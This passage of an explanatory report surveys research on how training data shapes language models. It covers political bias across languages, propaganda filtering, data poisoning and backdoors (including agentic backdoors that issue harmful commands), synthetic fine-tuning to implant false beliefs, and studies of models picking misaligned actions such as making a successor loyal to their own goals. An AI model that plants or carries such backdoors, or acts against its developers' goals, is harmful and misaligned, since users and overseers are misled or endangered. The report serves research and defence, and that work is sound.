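The old and new figures are not strictly comparable. *Cross-National Audit*, the project page for this test, explains that the repeat leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek mostly refused the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers give an incomplete picture. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the repeat of the memorisation test also changed the method, allowing the newer models to write up to 256 tokens where the older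 ones had 64.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Models' answers can also differ between languages on a subject that concerns many countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten pro-Russian and ten matching pro-Ukrainian. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and can range from −100 to 100.

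The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. It was closest to zero, at −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared these scores with public opinion and government policy. In countries with more Russia-leaning scores, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Their governments tended to give Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and, among 41 donors, less aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71).

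Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but does not trace any narrative through it. Ordinary news and conversation in countries friendly to Russia would produce the same correlations. The scores may also partly reflect how well the models handle each language. Since every score is below zero, a model that handled Sango poorly and gave middling ratings would appear to lean towards Russia. This is harder to rule out because the translations came from software and were checked only automatically.

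### Left and right in English training data

Political text in English-language training data leans left, without any one government coordinating it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training sets of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Olmo 3's post-training data had less political content, about 2.5%, but the ratio was higher, between 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news.

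The team then compared the documents with the models' own opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue they scored a dataset as

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. With 60 in support and 40 against, the score is 0.2. They scored the models by their agreement with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, asking about each one 2,160 times in varied wording. Averaged over pairs of models and datasets, the correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3 it was already above 0.9 before post-training, which suggests that the lean was mostly in place by then.

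Ceron and colleagues say that this doesn't prove causation. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, one per issue. The pretraining datasets are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's opinions would probably match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. This similarity may help explain why models from different developers have similar politics. Different ways of selecting web pages changed the strength of some leanings but not their direction.

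The team wants developers to document what their data contain, so that others can trace a model's opinions to their source. It does not recommend balancing the data, because giving every opinion equal space would mean including defenses of Nazism, and it doubts that true neutrality is possible.

### Filtering out propaganda

Some developers go further and remove political text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked websites listed as known propaganda sources, including sites banned in the EU. The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde used software to sort that text into 200 groups according to which words occur together, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history,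 war or LGBT people. This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The Chinese findings support filtering by more than lists of websites, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Filtering before training is also easier than correcting a model afterward. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove one influence from a trained model without making the model worse. State-coordinated text in one language can also shift a model's answers in other languages that share its tokens, so Russian propaganda might affect its answers in Ukrainian or Bulgarian.

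But the filter selects by subject, so it removes other writing on a subject along with the propaganda. It would probably remove an independent Russian journalist's report on the war as well as the state's version, and a memoir by a gay Russian too. Filtering also cannot restore what censors removed before the crawler arrived. Another government could require the same method for the opposite purpose.

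It is also unclear how much the filtering achieved, because none of the five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues used for the base model measures political lean. They cover grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and ask both about the war.

### Text about AI itself

Researchers have also run this kind of test on the subject of AI. The web contains much fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will imitate those systems. This possibility is known as self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want.

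In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about villainous robots and other nonhuman minds. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus roughly 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

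The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. The team held back a second set, based on a textbook, to test whether the effects carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

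| Training text | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to absorbed text, and they suggest that what people ordinarily write about AI makes a model choose worse. Adding more bad examples made little further difference, and none on the held-back questions. Good examples had by far the largest effect, even though the bad ones were still in the data. Tice and colleagues think this is partly because the good documents often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost no such situations.

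All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples ended up somewhat better than the ordinary one, so the harm from those examples did not last in this case. But when the team added bad examples only late in training, they had a lasting effect.

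The experiment is limited by its small models and two-option questions. The team also lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and measure how much the results vary by chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, either good or bad, and then on reasoning problems, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared. In chats, the models trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When tested as agents, all three were indistinguishable on average. One explanation OpenAI offers is that reading about AI misbehaviour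 at all, whether the examples are good or bad, makes the problem more noticeable to a model during later training.

This fits the argument in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Some readers of the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI escapes human control, had objected that such stories might come true by ending up in training data. The group replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. For example, Claude shares its developer's concern for animals, although most people who write online care less about them. The group also considers any one story a negligible part of the training data, and says developers could filter such stories out or add better ones if they turned out to matter.

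It is unsettled whether the timing of the added text matters. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when good examples were included throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), however, found that first-person reflections on values, attached to about a tenth of the documents, worked better when included from the start of training than when added late. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also describes the evidence on whether such effects survive post-training as mixed.

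The form of the text seems to matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified web documents linked to a misaligned persona inside a model. Further training on these documents did not produce coherent misbehaviour, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from them did, in up to about 10% of responses. One interpretation in the paper is that pretraining had already formed the persona and the questions and answers merely attached it to the role of assistant. If so, stories about bad AI could do little harm by themselves but still worsen the effects of a later mistake in post-training.

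Adding good examples may carry its own risk. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay from June 2026, speculates that a more capable model could recognise the added documents as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them.

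## Deliberate poisoning of training data

Data poisoning means planting text to influence the models that train on it. Chinese state journalists, by contrast, write for people, and models pick up their phrases incidentally. The best-known result on data poisoning is that 250 documents can compromise a model, whatever its size, but the experiment did not test whether 250 articles could give a model a new opinion.

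### Backdoors and belief manipulation

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is usually a string of characters that ordinary text never contains, so the model behaves normally for almost everyone. In belief manipulation, the attacker wants the model to favour a particular claim or product. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and point out that belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it can affect every user who raises the subject.

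The number of documents an attacker needs depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose a trigger appears in only 250 documents and is always followed by nonsense. The model then learns to associate the trigger only with nonsense. Another trillion tokens of ordinary text would not change this, because none of them contain the trigger.

Suppose 250 documents falsely say that Tennick Bridge is unsafe and 9,750 say that it is safe. The false claim has 2.5% of the coverage. If the training set and the number of accurate documents both grow tenfold while the attacker's 250 stay fixed, that share drops to about 0.26%. To reach half of the coverage, the attacker would need 9,750 documents in the first case and 97,500 in the second. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model does more than count documents. But they show why a fixed number of documents might be enough to plant a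 backdoor but not to change a belief. They also suggest that a subject few people write about has little protection.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this competition directly in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion weights, on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how many of the statements were false. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% of the time when 50% were, and more than 55% of the time when 90% or more were.

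True text therefore does limit the effect of a false claim, though not in exact proportion. The models had also learned the right answers in their original training, which probably helped. But counting repetitions doesn't fully explain the results, because common facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though the original training data presumably repeated the common ones more often. The extra training also contained only these facts, so we can't infer from the experiment how many documents it would take for a model to learn a false claim from an ordinary training set.

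*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a rough idea for a different setting, fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. It reports that implanting a false fact this way typically takes between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more if the fact is implausible.

### Early evidence that poisoning is practical

Much of the early research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so, and found two weaknesses.

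Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images afresh. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can replace the images that the dataset's compilers saw. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

The other weakness concerned Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They did not account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which would lower the real figure, and they made no edits to test the estimate. They also searched two image datasets and found no signs that anyone had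 exploited expired domains.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and post-trained the models on clean examples. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterward. One backdoor made the models answer with gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and another made them repeat their private instructions. The backdoor meant to stop the models from refusing harmful requests did not measurably last.

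The fourth attack, belief manipulation, used 100 comparisons. Half were between rival products, and half were factual questions, such as which of two mountains is taller, for which the attacker's answer was always wrong. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choices more than clean models did.

The gibberish backdoor also lasted at 0.001% of the data, a hundredth of the original dose. Zhang and colleagues tested beliefs only at the original dose of 100 million tokens, roughly as much text as 750 novels.

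### What 250 documents can do

If poisoning requires a fixed percentage of the training data, it gets harder as training sets grow. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned data when the training set is larger.

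The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They normally trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the trained model write gibberish, which the researchers measured by how unpredictable its text became.

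The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The attack had much the same effect on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller.

In a second experiment, the trigger made a model called Pythia switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and very little on the amount of clean text. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. The team then trained the model on 2,000 examples in which German questions received English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This test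 favours the defender because the examples directly opposed the unwanted behaviour, and a real developer might not know what that behaviour is.

These results don't show that 250 documents can implant an ideology. The model only had to produce gibberish after a trigger, which requires no coherent content, and no other text in the training data contradicted what should follow the trigger. To implant an ideology, the documents would have to change a model's answers on many subjects, however people phrase their questions, and outweigh the rest of the training data on those subjects. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training, and that more complex behaviours may need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than the most advanced ones.

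Even for simple behaviours, the effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which poisoned examples taught models to answer in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough, but 400 were not. The effect weakened when more clean examples diluted the 500 to an average of less than one per training batch of 128. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted among as many as 400,000 clean ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during pretraining.

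Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether a more complex behaviour survives post-training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a harmful command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on data containing 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to train them as agents.

Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. When the trigger could occur in an ordinary request, the smallest model succeeded on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model succeeded on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. Benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models' average score after pretraining was within a point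 of a clean model's.

Post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and among the model sizes tested, larger models retained it better. But the amount of poisoned data also mattered a lot. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, which contained about as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250, the rare string triggered the backdoor on only 1.4% of prompts.

### From a public comment to a training set

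Someone who wants to spread a belief also has to get their text past a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the copies through the software that prepared Olmo 3's training data.

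The estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the software keeps them when it extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the filters.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first figure comes from a sample of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% of which had comments. The last combines the pass rates of three filters. Of the pages, 28.8% passed general rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of what remained passed a quality classifier.

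At this rate, getting 250 documents into a training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013). That includes attempts on pages without comments, which would fail immediately.

The real number of attempts could be much higher. The estimate counts every page with comments as open to an attacker, but in the team's survey of such pages, only about 23% accepted comments without an account. Counting only those would lower the probability to about 0.03% and raise the number of attempts to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues also warn that websites may block automated posts in ways that a stored copy doesn't reveal, and that commercial developers may crawl and filter the web differently.

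The target of 250 is also doubtful because it comes from the gibberish experiment, where the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments averaged 37.5 words. By my count of tokens per word, 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents.

Graf and colleagues separately tested whether such text changes a model's preferences. For three pairs of rival companies, including Boeing and Airbus, they pretrained models of five sizes on data containing claims that one company was better than the other. They measured how often each model gave higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice. The table shows the change from a clean model, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison.

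| Weights in the model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the poison moved every model by about the same amount. Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, generally more of it in larger models. In the largest model, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels, no effect remained in that model after post-training.

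Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with their backdoors lasting better in larger models. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that larger models lose beliefs but keep backdoors, and all the models are small by current standards.

Even with only 0.001% poison, the largest model shifted by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after. But that dose is still about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the estimate. If 0.13% of attempts succeeded, placing them would take nearly 8 million attempts, for a shift of about two points in one small model. An attacker could instead publish pages for models to find by web search, which avoids the training pipeline.

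Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, and planted beliefs survive this better than backdoors do. When Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite several kinds of poison, 65.3% of the belief claims survived, compared with 1.2% of the gibberish and 1.0% of the text that taught a model to repeat its instructions. Of the examples meant to switch off refusals, 70% kept their harmful content but only 6.7% kept the trigger. Rewriting changes wording but preserves meaning, so it destroys a backdoor that depends on an exact string and leaves most ordinary claims intact.

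Online advertising turned out not to work as a way for attackers to poison training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the advertisements load only after a page opens in a browser.

### Where defences can act

Some defences protect the data before anyone trains on it. The compilers of an image dataset can publish a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that developers can discard files that have changed. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with hashes. This check catches tampered images, but it also rejects many harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash too. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

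Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The open web is harder to protect because it has no trusted originals to compare pages with and no editors to check them.

For the open web, Graf and colleagues suggest acting during text extraction. Today's filters mostly evaluate whole pages, so a bad comment can pass if it appears under a good article. The extraction software could remove comments or evaluate them separately from the article. Removing all comments would close this route but also discard much genuine discussion, including corrections that readers post under false articles.

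Developers can also use a text's provenance, or where it came from, to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This helps only when the source is a good guide to the content, and it was not for Chinese state media.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this would work better for choosing text to check more closely than for deciding what to delete. It would also miss an attacker's comment that was already there at the first crawl.

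How good a filter has to be depends on what the attacker wants. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents lets 250 through, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Against belief manipulation, the same filter would cut the false claim's share of the coverage to about a tenth, which helps if honest text on the subject is plentiful. It helps less in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect poisoning to be easier.

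Website operators can reduce poisoning through comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating what they post. About 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' survey use WordPress, so better protection in WordPress alone could cover many of the sites that allow comments.

Post-training may weaken any poison that gets through, as it did for the company preferences, but Hu and colleagues' results show that developers can't count on this. Standard tests may not reveal the problem. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

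Alber and colleagues therefore checked the answers themselves against a database of medical knowledge. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This approach needs an agreed body of facts, which medicine has and politics mostly lacks. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, which can stop a harmful action whatever the trigger was. Checking commands would not catch a slanted answer, because the agent can give one without running any.

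Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also measure their own exposure by planting harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several doses, and checking which ones remain at the end.

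## How firmly models hold beliefs put in by training

A planted claim that survives filtering and post-training may still have little effect if the model only repeats it. It matters more if the model adopts the claim, defends it when a user objects, and changes its answers on other subjects. To find out which happens, researchers train false claims into models, usually by fine-tuning, and compare them with unmodified copies.

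### Documents from an invented world

*Believe It or Not* tests synthetic document fine-tuning, a method for training a model to believe a chosen claim. Researchers first describe a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's consequences and the evidence for it. A language model then writes thousands of documents that such a world might contain, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and the researchers train an existing model to predict the documents' text, as in pretraining. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model.

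The team trained 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. To check whether the model reasoned from a claim or only recited it, the team set tasks where the claim mattered indirectly. For the cake claim, the model wrote software for a smart oven, advised on safety in bakery kitchens and estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Its answers usually fitted the false claim, except when the claim was absurd. The model gave the false answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

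A model that only had the claim in its instructions did about as well on these tasks. The team also challenged each model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models mostly kept claims from training but often dropped claims that were only in their instructions. Longer reasoning made little difference. One reasoning model acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F.

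Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept any fact placed in a special field of its instructions. On some questions, it used these facts almost as readily as if it had learned them from documents. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up these facts more often than models that had each learned a single fact from 10,000 documents.

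A model may keep defending a claim in an argument without believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may treat the claim as true only in some contexts. Researchers therefore also look at activations. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". The translations contained few such words for a false claim that the model had learned from documents, and many more for other false claims.

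In *Believe It or Not*, probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the false claims planted by training as true. The team then ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, with probes fitted to separate planted false claims from true statements. The table shows how the result varied by type of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
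| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

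Detection does not show that the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected those words.

Training only partly implanted the absurd claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to check a text. Training implanted a claim better when the original model had thought it more likely to be true, and this initial likelihood explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. This resembles the role of the prior in Griffiths and Kalish's theory, where an unlikely hypothesis needs stronger evidence.

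In one test, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened only the absurd claims, even though the model identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked. A model may therefore still learn a false story from a website that reprints it under a warning, although a proper fact-check, unlike these notices, also gives evidence against the story.

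The model did not come to believe the claim when every training conversation began with an order to pretend that it was true. Without the order, the model answered truthfully. The team suspects that it had learned to play a part without changing its ordinary answers.

### What repetition does

Synthetic documents give a model reasons and consequences along with a claim. Churina and colleagues relied more on repetition, restating 52 facts or their false counterparts in formats such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Most answers flipped once nearly all the statements were false.

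False answers replaced true ones while unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the models did not become noticeably less certain. Often a model kept preferring the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switched quickly. A developer who tested it shortly before the switch might see little wrong.

The researchers also worked out which answer each layer of a model favoured. In a model with 3 billion weights and 36 layers, the false answer overtook the true one mainly from layer 25 onward, though for some facts this happened much earlier.

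At first, the models could argue for their new answers. One that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium explained that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 training steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into fragments and repeated phrases. Training on only 52 facts may have contributed to this, so explanations might not break down in the same way when a false claim is scattered through ordinary text.

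*Layer of Truth* found well-known facts the easiest to flip, while *Believe It or Not* found claims that contradict basic knowledge the hardest to implant. These results seem to conflict, but getting a model to prefer Marseille to Paris as the capital of France is much easier than getting it to defend Marseille in a debate, which *Layer of Truth* did not test.

### From one political subject to others

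A trained-in opinion can spread further than a trained-in fact. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including guns, immigration and the economy. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on about 1,000 answers that shared one leaning and one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other subjects, and then tested the models on all six. GPT-4 scored each new answer −1 for left, 0 for neutral or 1 for right.

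After training on right-leaning answers about guns, GPT-3.5 gave right-leaning answers about the economy 87% of the time, up from 9%. Its average score on the economy rose from −0.78 to +0.80, a shift of 1.58 out of a possible 2. Llama 2's score rose less, from −0.66 to +0.27. In further tests on Llama 2, training on 100 examples was enough to strongly shift its answers on two other subjects. A substantial shift also remained when the researchers mixed 1,000 political examples with about 50,000 general ones.

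These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the prompt asked for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The same training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.85 and Llama 2 by 0.34 on 62 questions from the Political Compass, an online quiz, with a different model judging the answers.

It is not very surprising that partisan answers on guns affect answers on the economy, since Americans' opinions on the two tend to go together and the models had read a great deal of American political writing. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed that much milder text can have a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers that were mostly factually defensible and passed moderation. Some covered economics in dry academic prose, and others covered music or workplace policy. One set of 50 answers, in the style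 of a human resources consultant, emphasised systemic causes and the affected employee's view. It moved the model left on other subjects about 90% as far as 200 left-leaning economics answers did.

The original model never expressed extreme views when asked open questions about social groups. The model trained on right-leaning economics did so in 28% of its answers, and one trained on 100 answers in the voice of a conservative country music fan did so in 51%.

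The team also put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions, but fine-tuning generally had a larger effect on other subjects. A developer could use such a prompt to preview how a dataset might shift a model without fine-tuning it, though the preview would miss some of the change.

Graham and colleagues think that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers as that person. This fits the results for the persona of a snobbish classical music professor, which moved the model right on some subjects but left on the environment. Other findings look more like loose word association. For example, models trained on right-leaning answers became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026)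 reports that even training a model to support certain sports teams occasionally produced political answers far from the original model's.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the test. On a standard set of opinion survey questions, right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1's partisan score only from 0.05 to 0.01, and left-leaning training moved it to 0.07. Mixing an equal amount of neutral data into the training data reduced the shifts but did not reliably remove them. The left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift and still leaned left on all ten other subjects tested, while the right-leaning economics model was still significantly shifted on only two.

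### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour as well as its opinions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to bad behaviour in general is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. The faults in the code therefore don't explain the effect on their own, and it seems to matter whether the training examples show someone hiding a fault from the user.

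The change may be so broad because training produces a general change of character more easily than a rule that applies only to code, as research cited by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggests.

Their own experiments show that training examples can cause misalignment without being harmful. They sorted wrong answers into five levels by how wrong they were and fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-weight model, on each level. In trivia, an answer at the mildest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the worst level might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the models unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. For models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability.

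The team proposes that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to state things it still represents as false. Across all four subjects, training on answers that the original model had rated less likely produced more misalignment. But the answers rated least likely were also the most absurd, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of disbelief from that of absurdity.

A further test compared two ways of generating false answers about the same facts. The team chose 12 recent facts for which the original model strongly favored the true version. For one set of answers, they told a model to assert the false version of each fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true, and its consequences. They deleted these instructions before training, so both sets contained only ordinary questions and answers.

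The coherent story caused less misalignment than the order for 11 of the 12 facts. It also produced deeper belief, since after training on the story, a probe usually rated the false version as more true than the real one. Among models trained on the ordered falsehoods, misalignment was higher when the probe still favoured the truth more strongly, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. But belief cannot be the whole explanation, because misalignment was lower with the story even when the probe's preference for the truth was the same.

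The instruction to pretend in *Believe It or Not* worked differently because it stayed in the training text, so the model could learn to assert the falsehood only when told to. If the instruction is deleted, a model learns to assert the falsehood unprompted. Insecure code presented as teaching material may similarly be harmless because the training text explains why the code is bad.

### Whether coherent falsehoods are safer

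Developers can worry less about falsehoods that come with a good story only when the harm in question is general misconduct, which is what the questions used by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reveal. Those questions don't measure the damage done by the false claim itself. If a coherent set of articles convinces a model that a dangerous bridge is safe, the model may show no misconduct on those questions and still direct people across the bridge. Deeper belief makes this harm worse, because the model is more likely to use the claim in its plans and less likely to drop it when someone objects.

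Coherent falsehoods are also no easier to filter out. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, judging harm, flagged at most 1.2%. The same tools caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The team also measured how strongly each dataset activated directions inside the model linked to traits such as dishonesty. Both kinds of false data scored higher than matching true data, but they scored about the same as each other, so the measure did not show which would cause more misalignment. A developer screening real web pages would also have no matching true versions to compare them with.

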